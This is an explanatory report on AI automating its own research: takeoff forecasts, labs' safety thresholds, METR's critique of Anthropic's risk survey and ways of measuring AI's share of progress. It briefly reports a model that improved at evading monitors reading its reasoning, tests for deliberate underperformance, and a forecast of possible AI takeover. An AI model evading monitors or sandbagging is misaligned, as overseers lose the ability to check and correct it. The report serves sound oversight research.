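Human code review is the clearest case so far. Anthropic reports that it became a new bottleneck as AI produced more code. The company's response includes an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change before it enters the codebase. Anthropic also reports that its staff now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

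A lab can therefore remove this limit by accepting less human checking. On 30 November 2026 the heads of the UK's AI Security Institute described the same pressure in a letter to the prime minister. According to Inc. Russia, they warned that if AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and errors missed at this stage could affect later generations of models. This suggests another way for a step to occur, in which capability improves smoothly but the pace jumps on the day a company stops requiring a person's approval.

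Research judgement, often called "taste", is the most disputed part of the remaining work. It includes deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. Anthropic suggests that taste might be just another capability that AI lacks at first and then acquires, as happened with explaining why a joke is funny. It also argues that paradigm-shifting ideas come years apart, and that Claude already excels at the incremental work in between.

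The opposing argument is that it is difficult to train a model to choose research programmes. Models learn fastest where a computer can check the answer, and no computer can check now which programme will pay off in five years. Even experienced researchers can't reliably predict this, so it is hard to assemble examples for a model to learn from.

P-Zero Research, a company, has tried to measure taste on tasks with checkable answers. The AI Futures Project reports preliminary results that put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts. Patrika's *रिकर्सिव सेल्फ-इम्प्रूवमेंट*, an October 2026 article in Hindi, reports that AI's experimental research ability on P-Zero's test has doubled every three months since December 2025. These results are strong evidence that current methods can produce at least some taste. They are weaker evidence about AI's ability to choose long-term directions, because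 the test leaves out judgements that nobody can check quickly.

### Arguments for a gradual change

In 2008, before today's language models existed, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether the change would be sudden or gradual. Yudkowsky argued that one AI system able to redesign itself could quickly go far beyond human ability, a case he later developed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Hanson thought that progress would come from many small innovations spread across many organisations, so no single system would get far ahead of everyone else. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AI slightly worse than a transformative system would arrive first and would already be speeding up the economy. This continuous takeoff was "slow" only by comparison with Yudkowsky's, since world output would double over four years before it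 first doubled within one. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months.

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, argued in February 2026 that the automation of AI research is unlikely to happen in a single recognisable event, and that in an important sense it is already happening. Labs are adding AI workers to many kinds of work at once, mostly out of public view. Ball also points out that AI already improves faster than most people can follow. An outsider might not notice if progress became several times faster, particularly if the products still looked familiar.

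thezvi, the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz, agrees that no single moment marks the start of RSI but thinks it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun. By then, people would be increasingly out of the loop, and each advance would bring the next one sooner, with many years' worth of progress still to come. Ball's own later work is consistent with this. The November essay that separates weak from strong recursion describes the strong kind, in which a technology plans and builds its successor, as something that has never happened in history. A boundary can be hard to date and still separate two very different situations.

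In the 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes the stronger claim that friction will prevent a fast takeoff. Lambert accepts that models are becoming central to their own development, but expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. A runaway loop needs models to keep improving themselves, each improvement to lead to a bigger one, and the process to lose no efficiency. Lambert thinks friction breaks down all three conditions.

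One source of friction is that AI optimises single measures well, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model with lower test error is not always more useful, and Lambert estimates that over 90% of the challenge in the later stages of training is getting the last 1–3% of performance without damaging other abilities. Lambert remembers earlier excitement, during a PhD from 2017 to 2022, about software that would design models automatically, but it never changed researchers' jobs.

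Lambert also doubts that a lab could make good use of a huge AI workforce. A researcher gains a lot by moving from one agent to three or four. Some people can use 30 or 40, but few could think of 300 or 400 worthwhile tasks every day. If AI managed the agents instead, Lambert expects it would soon run into the same problem, because copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions.

*Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, supports this part of the argument with data. It finds that running more agents in parallel helps solve many problems sooner but adds much less on harder problems. In the experiments Naam reviews, the gains often shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He acknowledges having less experimental data than he would like.

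Mathematics is the main counterexample. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* reports the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI now excels, where great persistence turns up many results that people had overlooked. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, an OpenAI system took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem and one of the most famous in mathematics. Many people attribute the solution to a large swarm of agents.

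Patel's comparison fits some kinds of research better than others. A system can check a step in a proof, or whether a piece of code runs faster, quickly and with little compute. Finding out whether a new training method makes a leading model more useful may take weeks and a great deal of compute. AI could improve suddenly at work that is quick to check while Lambert's frictions continued to slow work that takes longer to check.

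Lambert's last point is that a lab is unlikely to give AI billions of dollars' worth of computers to use without supervision. The experiments that agents now run alone cost less than $1 million a day, and people will go on deciding who gets the rest of the compute. But this limit is the companies' choice, and competition could push them to relax it.

### Thresholds and three futures

Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark has given the best-known odds for a specific threshold, an AI model fully training its successor. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, he put the chance of this happening by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. He described a system that people could ask to make a better version of itself and that would do so completely autonomously. As evidence, he cited a technological trend that he expected, if anything, to speed up. Patrika reports that he has since moved the estimate a year earlier,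 to 2027.

Critics question whether the trend leads to that threshold. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* quotes Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who says that having AI write more code shows the technology is helpful but is not "a great leap". Amdahl's law partly supports this objection, because more AI-written code means that f is rising but is little evidence of how hard the remaining tasks are. Scientific American also notes that Anthropic's warning came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. A commercial motive is a reason to check the evidence, but it does not make the forecast wrong.

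Anthropic's own essay from June 2026 is less definite than Clark and describes three possible futures.

- **The trend stalls.** Great research judgement might not come from more compute and data, in which case further progress would need a new idea. Chips or electricity might also run short. Anthropic thinks this unlikely, because no capability it can measure has levelled off so far.
- **Efficiency gains compound.** AI does most of the development work while people still set directions and judge results. Anthropic thinks this is where the evidence currently points.
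- **AI builds its own successors.** Compute, or the speed at which AI finds ways to use it better, sets the pace, and most human effort moves to oversight.

Anthropic argues that acceleration in the second future would compound even if Claude never acquired good research taste, because people would spend most of their time on the "single-digit fraction" of the work that sets direction. By Amdahl's law, if that fraction stayed at 5%, the speedup could never exceed 20-fold. Yet the same scenario has 100-person companies doing the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, which would require the human share to fall to at most 1% or 0.1%, respectively. The gains can keep compounding only if the human share keeps shrinking, which brings the second future closer to the third.

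### Forecasts of full automation

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) treats the transition as a series of milestones. The first is the automated coder, reached when a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The next is the superhuman AI researcher, which can automate all AI research and has the research taste of the best human researcher. Superintelligence comes later, when AI's lead over the best people at virtually every cognitive task is twice the best people's lead over the typical professional.

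These milestones are points on a continuous curve, though they look like steps. The same formulas apply before and after each one. A company could pass the first milestone without any visible event, because the milestone is defined by what the company would choose if it had to, and no company has to choose.

The main limit on progress changes along the way. Once AI has automated coding, the lab runs short of compute for experiments, so further gains in coding matter less and less. Progress then depends more on choosing good experiments, and on whether AI's skill at choosing them, its research taste, improves faster than ideas get harder to find. In the median case of the December 2025 model, it does not. If only taste improved, each doubling of research speed would take 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got shorter in 38% of simulations. The outcomes range from superintelligence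 within months of the superhuman researcher to a rapid acceleration that dies down until more compute arrives. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, put the chance of going from automated coder to superintelligence in under a year at 30%, and in under three years at 60%.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds mathematically that progress cannot approach a vertical line unless the time for one trip around the loop rapidly approaches zero. Growth could still be faster than exponential even if trips don't become that short. Training runs are one obstacle to such rapid trips. Adding them made very fast takeoffs less likely in the AI Futures Project's model when it was updated in August.

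The August update also shows how a gradual trend can lead to a milestone. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, estimated that AI multiplied the productivity of software engineers at leading labs by a factor of 2, that the part of this factor above 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a factor of 20. On those figures, the factor would reach 3 after five months, 5 after ten, 9 after fifteen and 17 after twenty, and would pass 20 in the spring of 2028. The trend has no jump, although most of the gain comes in the last few months.

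By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had sharply revised their August forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. They took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of the August forecasts had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All the forecasters now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development.

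The forecasters reached this date in several ways. Extending the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line gives the second half of 2027. Anthropic's published automation levels give late 2027, and employees' estimates of their productivity give mid-2028. None of these three methods assumes that automation will speed up progress further, so an early date does not depend on a sudden transition. When the forecasters kept only the runs of their full model that matched the 1.7 figure, the median moved to February 2027.

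The table compares these forecasts with others from the same year, including one from AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | Median 2032 |
| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | Automated coder | Median mid-2028 |
| Clark, in Axios | 2026 | AI fully trains its successor | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
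| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% for 2027 |

These forecasts concern different events, and some have been unstable. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, mainly because the group changed how it represented AI's contribution to research. Eleven months later, Lifland's median for a superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027, in large part because of a single outside report. METR's own range for the acceleration at Anthropic is 1.3 to 3. The UK's AI Security Institute is more cautious. It warned in its letter that automation could speed up progress substantially in 2027, but acknowledged that nobody knows when or by how much. It listed scarce compute, scarce training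 data and AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results as factors that could slow progress.

### Why the disagreement persists

Researchers close to the work are also divided. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) describes interviews with 25 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Princeton, Berkeley and Stanford. The resulting paper, *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compares these interviews with two smaller studies, one by Owen (eight researchers) and one by Leibowich and colleagues (five).

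Field found broad agreement that AI begins as a tool that speeds people up, then becomes a collaborator that makes design decisions and poses problems, and finally runs complete research cycles by itself. In the last phase, results improve when people stop overseeing the work. This is close to Cotra's "supremacy", and it gives companies a reason to remove people even if AI could still work with them.

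The interviewees disagreed about whether current methods lead that far. Of the 21 who clearly addressed the question, 12 expected existing trends to continue until AI matches human AI researchers. Those who doubted that RSI was near most often said that general intelligence may need a breakthrough, such as in memory, creativity or the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. They disagreed with the others about whether producing a paradigm-shifting idea differs in degree or in kind from what models already do.

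The interviewees also disagreed about whether improvements would build on one another, the "recursive" part of RSI. At some point in their interviews, 16 of the 25 expressed scepticism about this. At least three of those 16 must also have been among the 12 who expected AI to match human researchers. The two views are compatible if the returns to research (r) are below 1.

People at the leading companies took RSI more seriously than academics did. The interviewees offered Field three explanations: believers choose to work at AI companies, staff there have watched models repeatedly exceed expectations, and companies benefit from hype. The views of lab staff deserve more weight if they see better evidence, but less if selection and commercial interest explain the gap. The interviews can't separate these explanations, and a sample of 25 can't show how common each view is in the field.

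The participants at the Georgetown workshop in July 2025 split into similar camps. Some expected rapid progress to AI far beyond human ability, and others expected slower progress that levels off with AI still below human performance in important areas. Toner and colleagues found that participants often talked past one another because they were using different models of automation. Some assumed that gains multiply as AI takes over more tasks, which either leads to an explosion or fizzles out when research yields too little. Others were thinking of the bottlenecks of Amdahl's law, or of the expanding pie.

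Their most important finding is that new evidence may not settle the matter in advance, because each camp can explain away results that seem to favour the other. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. When AI automates more tasks, those who expect fast progress see a process that will accelerate, but the other camp may reply that these tasks were unusually easy to specify and grade, so rapid progress only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

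Reactions to METR's report on Anthropic followed this pattern more than a year later. Lifland and colleagues treated it as their main reason to expect a superhuman researcher in 2027. Ball, writing in Hyperdimensional, saw ample evidence of weak recursion in the same report but almost none of strong recursion. METR had measured progress on well-specified tasks, and Ball suspected that people were still doing most of the work of specifying them.

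Toner and colleagues arrange research tasks on a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, proposing ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. Full automation requires AI to reach the top rung, but there may be little evidence of progress on that rung until shortly before AI reaches it. They suggest measuring how long AI takes to move from each lower rung to the next, which could give some warning of when it will reach the top. When they wrote their report, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs.

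## Where do the labs' own safety rules draw the line?

The leading labs have said they will strengthen their safeguards once AI does enough of their research, so each has had to set a threshold, even though the change may be gradual. These thresholds appear in their safety frameworks, which are company policies that match protections to levels of AI capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set different thresholds and measure different things.

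### The current thresholds

OpenAI last updated its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of the company's approach. Anthropic has revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times since completely rewriting it in February, most recently on 8 July. Google DeepMind last updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April.

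| Threshold | What has to be true | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. | Likeness to a human worker |
| OpenAI, Critical (either condition) | The model is a superhuman research scientist. | Likeness to a human worker |
| | The model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months. | Pace of progress |
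| Anthropic, automated research (either condition) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. | Absence of people |
| | AI capabilities advance twice as fast as before, plausibly in large part because of automated research. | Pace of progress |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration level 1 | Use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. | Pace of progress |
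| Google DeepMind, automation level 1 | The model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same total cost. | Absence of people |

A comparison with a human worker is hard to apply because AI's skills are uneven. A model may find bugs faster than any engineer and still need help deciding which ones matter. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a May 2026 essay, argues that OpenAI gives no criterion for distinguishing a "superhuman research-scientist" from models that are already superhuman at narrow tasks.

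Anthropic's safety policy used to include a threshold of this kind, which a model would cross if it could fully automate entry-level research work. In February, Anthropic (2026) judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on more subjective assessments than the company would like.

Measuring pace avoids the comparison with people but requires a baseline. Anthropic's threshold is progress twice as fast as both the rate it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. If effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, with compute and algorithmic efficiency each tripling, twice the pace means growth of about 81-fold a year, because two years' growth has to fit into one.

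Anthropic has had to clarify twice what it means by a doubling. Readers pointed out that the February wording could mean either the pace of AI progress or researchers' productivity. In April the company specified that it meant the pace of progress, since doubling the input to research does not necessarily double the output.

The July revision dealt with a harder case. Suppose progress would have slowed to 60% of its old pace without AI, but reaches 120% with it. AI has doubled the pace, but an observer sees only a 20% increase. Anthropic decided that a lab whose progress is steady or slowing has not crossed the threshold, however much of that progress it owes to AI, because whatever is holding progress back might continue to offset AI's contribution. The company wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic RSI, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

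This is a reasonable way to detect a runaway loop, but it does not address the danger of relying on AI work that a lab's staff cannot fully check. The lab in this example gets half of its progress from AI and may depend heavily on such work. Anthropic covers part of that danger elsewhere in the policy, under the risk of misaligned AI (AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings.

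Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially", so the company has to judge whether its acceleration level has been reached. The level also applies only once the acceleration has happened. Anthropic's threshold counts an expected doubling as well as an observed one, which could give Anthropic more time to prepare.

The thresholds for replacing staff depend on whether AI could do their jobs, so a lab could cross them with its whole staff still at work. They also depend on cost. An AI workforce that cost four times as much as the people it could replace would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

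### What happens when a lab crosses

OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm. At the Critical level, it also requires such safeguards during development, even if it has no plans to release the model.

Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against model theft at each level, with exceptional security for full automation. It also requires a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable) before external release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development of the model.

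Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats, worrying behaviour by staff or models, and training processes or data that conflict with its constitution, the public document that defines what its models should be like. Its policy also recommends measures for the whole industry, such as security that could withstand attackers backed by leading states, but the company does not promise to adopt these alone. It commits to delaying development if it has a clear lead over its competitors but cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or if its protections are weaker than those of competitors that have all made such a case.

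### One lab, different answers

A hypothetical lab's effective compute grew ninefold a year before AI helped with research. Its researchers now work with agents that can do the work of a good mid-career engineer, and algorithmic efficiency improves ninefold a year instead of threefold. But chips are scarce, so compute only doubles each year. Effective compute therefore grows 18-fold a year, which is about 1.3 times the old pace on a log scale. The lab has crossed OpenAI's High threshold. Whether it has reached Google DeepMind's acceleration level depends on what counts as substantial, and it is well short of the doubled pace in Anthropic's threshold.

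A year later, chips are plentiful again. Compute triples and algorithmic efficiency improves 27-fold, so effective compute grows 81-fold. The lab now crosses Anthropic's threshold, provided that AI plausibly caused much of the doubling and the trend points to further acceleration. People still choose every research direction, so neither company's condition for full automation is met. OpenAI's condition of five times the 2024 pace is also far from met. If the lab's old pace were the 2024 baseline, measured in effective compute, meeting that condition would require growth of about 59,000-fold a year.

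A lab could also meet the conditions for full automation before its pace of research changes much. This might happen if AI could do every research job but the lab kept its staff in charge or had too little compute for more experiments. Readers therefore learn little from a lab's public statement that it has "not crossed the threshold" unless the lab also says which threshold it means.

### How labs test for a crossing

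Labs use three kinds of evidence: tests of the model, staff opinions, and records of how fast their own research is advancing. Google DeepMind says it can use its own records for its machine learning levels because it does not expect any other group to put much more effort into AI research than it does. With weapons, by contrast, an attacker might work harder than Google to make a model help.

OpenAI relies heavily on tests. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with that model in September, describes five. The most direct test uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05%, below the level OpenAI treats as indicating High capability. In another test, a model has to speed up the training of a small language model on a single chip. OpenAI notes that success at this does not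 demonstrate that a model can design and run frontier training.

These tests measure individual parts of research, while the High threshold concerns the whole model's effect on researchers' work. OpenAI has also had to replace earlier tests, one because models were approaching the maximum score and another because it included problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. OpenAI has separately surveyed its staff on how its model compares with a mid-career engineer, a question closer to the threshold's wording.

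The May essay criticises the lack of outside checks. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, self-improvement was the only tracked category with no external evaluators. Outside organisations tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities, and whether it deliberately underperformed. The essay argues that independent bodies should decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, because labs have a strong commercial interest in continuing.

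### METR's review of Anthropic's case

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker Anthropic model, automating research in any field. Models had reached the top of the scale on most of its tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the most detailed outside check on such a decision, found this evidence inadequate.

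The survey's crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who put the chance at 45% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer, although only the 0.1% estimate would have supported a claim of very low risk. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

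Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic followed up with them and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR worried that people might feel pressure to imply low risk in these follow-ups, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in the summaries Anthropic gave it.

One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR more accurately wrote that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

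The survey's framing may also have pushed answers downwards. Its title named the safety level at stake, and the table containing the main question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's trials of AI's effect on software developers had already made it doubt that people can judge that effect accurately.

Even a perfect survey would not answer METR's objection to the overall argument. Anthropic had argued that AI could not fully automate research and inferred that the risk was low. But progress could still speed up enormously if AI wrote all the code, ran every experiment and analysed the results while people only set the direction. Amdahl's law supports this objection, because it allows a nearly 20-fold speedup while people still do 5% of the work. A rule that tests only whether AI can do research without people could therefore miss most of the acceleration.

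METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also relied on its own evaluations and other outside evidence, including several months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Public use provides useful evidence, but it comes too late to inform decisions about a new model, and there is none for a model used only inside the company.

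The review was not fully independent. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic could remove sensitive information or veto publication. It made no redactions, and METR wants future agreements to exclude a general veto.

### What Anthropic changed

METR (2026) published two versions of its review on 8 May, one of Anthropic's report as it stood and one that accounted for corrections it expected Anthropic to make. METR expected Anthropic to state that one employee had never answered the survey's main question, and that the survey assumed only "modest" improvements to the surrounding software.

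Anthropic had also changed its rules on external review in April, shortly before METR published. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can now request an outside review of any risk report and approve the reviewers. Otherwise, a full outside review is required only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public report leaves out important information. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the Trust had not requested a review of the next report, which came out in August.

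In that report, Anthropic addressed the pace of progress as well as full automation. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI was significantly speeding up its research, but did not believe AI was doubling its speed. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic was "less confident" than before that it had not reached the threshold. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains that Anthropic's best task-based tests no longer distinguished between models, and that the company kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low".

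Anthropic had narrowed the threshold only five weeks earlier. On Benzinga's account, the change probably did not decide the result, though a company that can change its rule shortly before applying it invites suspicion. The July revision excluded cases in which AI doubles the pace only relative to what would have happened without it, and Anthropic did not believe it had reached even that point. METR's October estimate puts the acceleration at Anthropic between 1.3-fold and threefold, so it could be below or above a doubling.

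### How the newest models rate

GPT-6.2 Astra has crossed one of these thresholds. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated Astra High for self-improvement and rated GPT-6.2 Sol, released the same day, below that level. GPT-6 Astra had also been below it eleven weeks earlier. The High rating does not mean that GPT-6.2 Astra can do research without people or that progress has reached five times its 2024 pace, which are the conditions for Critical.

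OpenAI describes GPT-6.2 Astra as the first model at this level that it has deployed externally, so an internal model may have reached it earlier. OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and its checks of the model's alignment, but thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's finding that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi credits OpenAI with openly acknowledging the High rating, but doubts that its safeguards would be enough in the cases that matter most.

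No comparable rating has been widely reported for Claude Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4. Anthropic's August report covers its models only up to July, so it does not include Mythos 5.2, which came out in November. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already assessed. The August report also covers unreleased systems. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that appeared more powerful than the strongest Mythos model of the time.

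Google DeepMind's framework requires an assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model such as Gemini 4. If the company finds that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety, it aims to inform the appropriate government authorities, but it makes no similar commitment to tell the public. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk considers the April version of the framework an improvement but finds that it still relies on the company's internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders.

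## What would it mean to say that a share of progress is due to AI?

To apply a threshold like Anthropic's, which counts a doubled pace only if AI plausibly caused much of it, a lab has to decide what AI's share of progress means. Four quantities are easy to confuse:

- The share of output is the fraction of some product, such as lines of code, that AI produces.
- The share of tasks led is the fraction of research tasks on which AI does most of the work while people supervise, which is AL4 or higher on Epoch AI's scale.
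- Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than the same person or team would without it.
- The counterfactual share is the part of progress that would not have happened if the lab had not used AI.

Suppose that agents write 90% of a lab's code, lead 40% of its research tasks and raise its researchers' output 2.5-fold, and that the pace of progress is the square root of the product of compute and labour. AI then multiplies the pace by 1.58 (the square root of 2.5), so without AI the lab would have made 63% as much progress. The remaining 37% is AI's counterfactual share. The lab could truthfully put AI's contribution at 90%, 40% or 37%.

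### Why one figure does not convert into another

AI's share of output doesn't measure how much total output has grown. If a team wrote 100 lines of code a day before it had AI and still produces 100, with AI writing 90 of them, AI's share is 90% but the team is no faster. If people still write 100 lines and AI writes another 900, AI's share is also 90%, but output has grown tenfold.

A share of tasks leaves out how long each task used to take, how much faster AI does it and how useful the extra work is. Cunningham (2025) gives a formula for turning time savings on some tasks into an overall gain. In slightly different notation, it is:

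gain = (1 − a + a · b^(ε−1))^(1/(ε−1))

Here a is the share of working time that people used to spend on the tasks AI speeds up, b is how many times faster those tasks now go, and ε (epsilon) is the elasticity of substitution between those tasks and the rest of the work. At ε = 0 the formula reduces to Amdahl's law.

Suppose AI speeds up half of the work. If it doubles the speed of that half, the overall gain is 1.3-fold at ε = 0 and 1.5-fold at ε = 2, so the elasticity hardly matters. If it makes that half ten times as fast, the gain is 1.8-fold at ε = 0 and 5.5-fold at ε = 2, so estimates of the overall gain become less reliable as AI gets faster. Cunningham warns that assuming a constant elasticity is risky when time savings are large, and would rather measure how people change the time they spend on a task as it gets faster.

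Kwa (2026) used the volume of code to get around this problem for Anthropic, where each contributor merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps with nothing else, the simplest model puts their uplift at the square root of eight, or 2.83. Changing the elasticity makes little difference, because the volume of code already reflects how researchers divide their time:

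| Elasticity between code and other work | Implied coding speedup | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91 |

The pace of progress rises by less than the uplift, because it also depends on compute. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which pace is labour to the power of 0.55 times compute to the power of 0.45. If compute stays fixed, the uplift of 2.83 from eight times as much code multiplies the pace by 1.77, and doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5.

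Even 2.83 may be too high. AI probably helps more with low-stakes code than with high-stakes code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to 2.33–2.66. If AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, the range falls to 1.84–2.08. On the other hand, the model leaves out work other than coding, where AI surely gives some help. Kwa settles on about 2.5 for coding agents alone, and notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. As another example of a gap between code and results, a reader told Kwa that their team can test more product ideas than before, but good ones turn up about as often as they used to.

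### Dividing the credit between AI and compute

Dividing the credit is difficult even when every quantity is known exactly. Suppose again that pace is the square root of compute times effective labour. A lab's compute rises fourfold, and AI raises its effective labour fourfold. The table shows the pace for each combination.

| | Original compute | Four times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 1 | 2 |
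| With AI | 2 | 4 |

Suppose AI and extra compute each double the pace of progress, together raising it from 1 to 4, a gain of 3. Removing either one would lower the pace from 4 to 2. Measured this way, each contributes 2, and the contributions add up to more than the whole gain because part of the gain needs both. AI's share of the gain is one third if it is counted first, as raising the pace from 1 to 2, and two thirds if it is counted last, as raising the pace from 2 to 4. Averaging over both orders gives one half, which is AI's share under the Shapley value from game theory.

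In this example, AI made researchers four times as productive and progress was four times as fast, but the productivity gain explains only part of the speedup, because fourfold labour alone would only have doubled the pace.

A multiplier depends less than a share on whether AI or the extra compute comes first. In this model, AI doubles the pace in either order, but only because the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is exactly 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, with equal weights on compute and labour, AI would multiply the pace by 1.6 and account for 20% of the gain if it came first, compared with 2.5 and 80% if it came last.

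AI's share of a speed-up is also different from its share of all progress. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's estimate of 80% covers only the recent speed-up at Anthropic. If the pace has doubled, removing 80% of the increase would leave a pace 1.2 times the original. The doubled pace is about 1.7 times that, which is the multiplier Lifland and colleagues used. AI's counterfactual share of progress would then be 40%.

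All of these calculations compare the lab with an imagined version of itself without AI, and the result depends on which version is used. Without AI, the lab might have hired more engineers, or used the chips that now run its agents for experiments. Either would make AI's counterfactual share smaller. But AI may also have paid for some of the extra compute, since better models bring in revenue, and that would make its share larger. The share also depends on whether the imagined lab never had AI or loses it tomorrow. If it loses AI tomorrow, staff who have relied on agents for a year may be out of practice and responsible for a lot of code that nobody has read.

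### What controlled trials found

The most direct way to measure uplift is to let people use AI on some of their tasks, chosen at random, and compare the results. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The developers listed real bugs to fix and features to add, and completed 246 of these tasks, which took about two hours each. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. Because they defined the tasks before the coin flip, AI could not appear to help just by producing wordier code or splitting one job into several.

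The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed AI had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics had predicted a cut of 39%, and experts in machine learning a cut of 38%.

Screen recordings helped explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for output and reviewing it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They also produced 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take, so measuring productivity by lines of code would have shown a gain from AI.

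The measured slowdown is now out of date. Developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their own large, mature codebases so well that AI could help them less than it would on a new project. The study also had so few developers that the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%. It is still relevant because the effect that developers perceived differed by about 40 percentage points from the effect on their recorded times.

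METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 (16 developers) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
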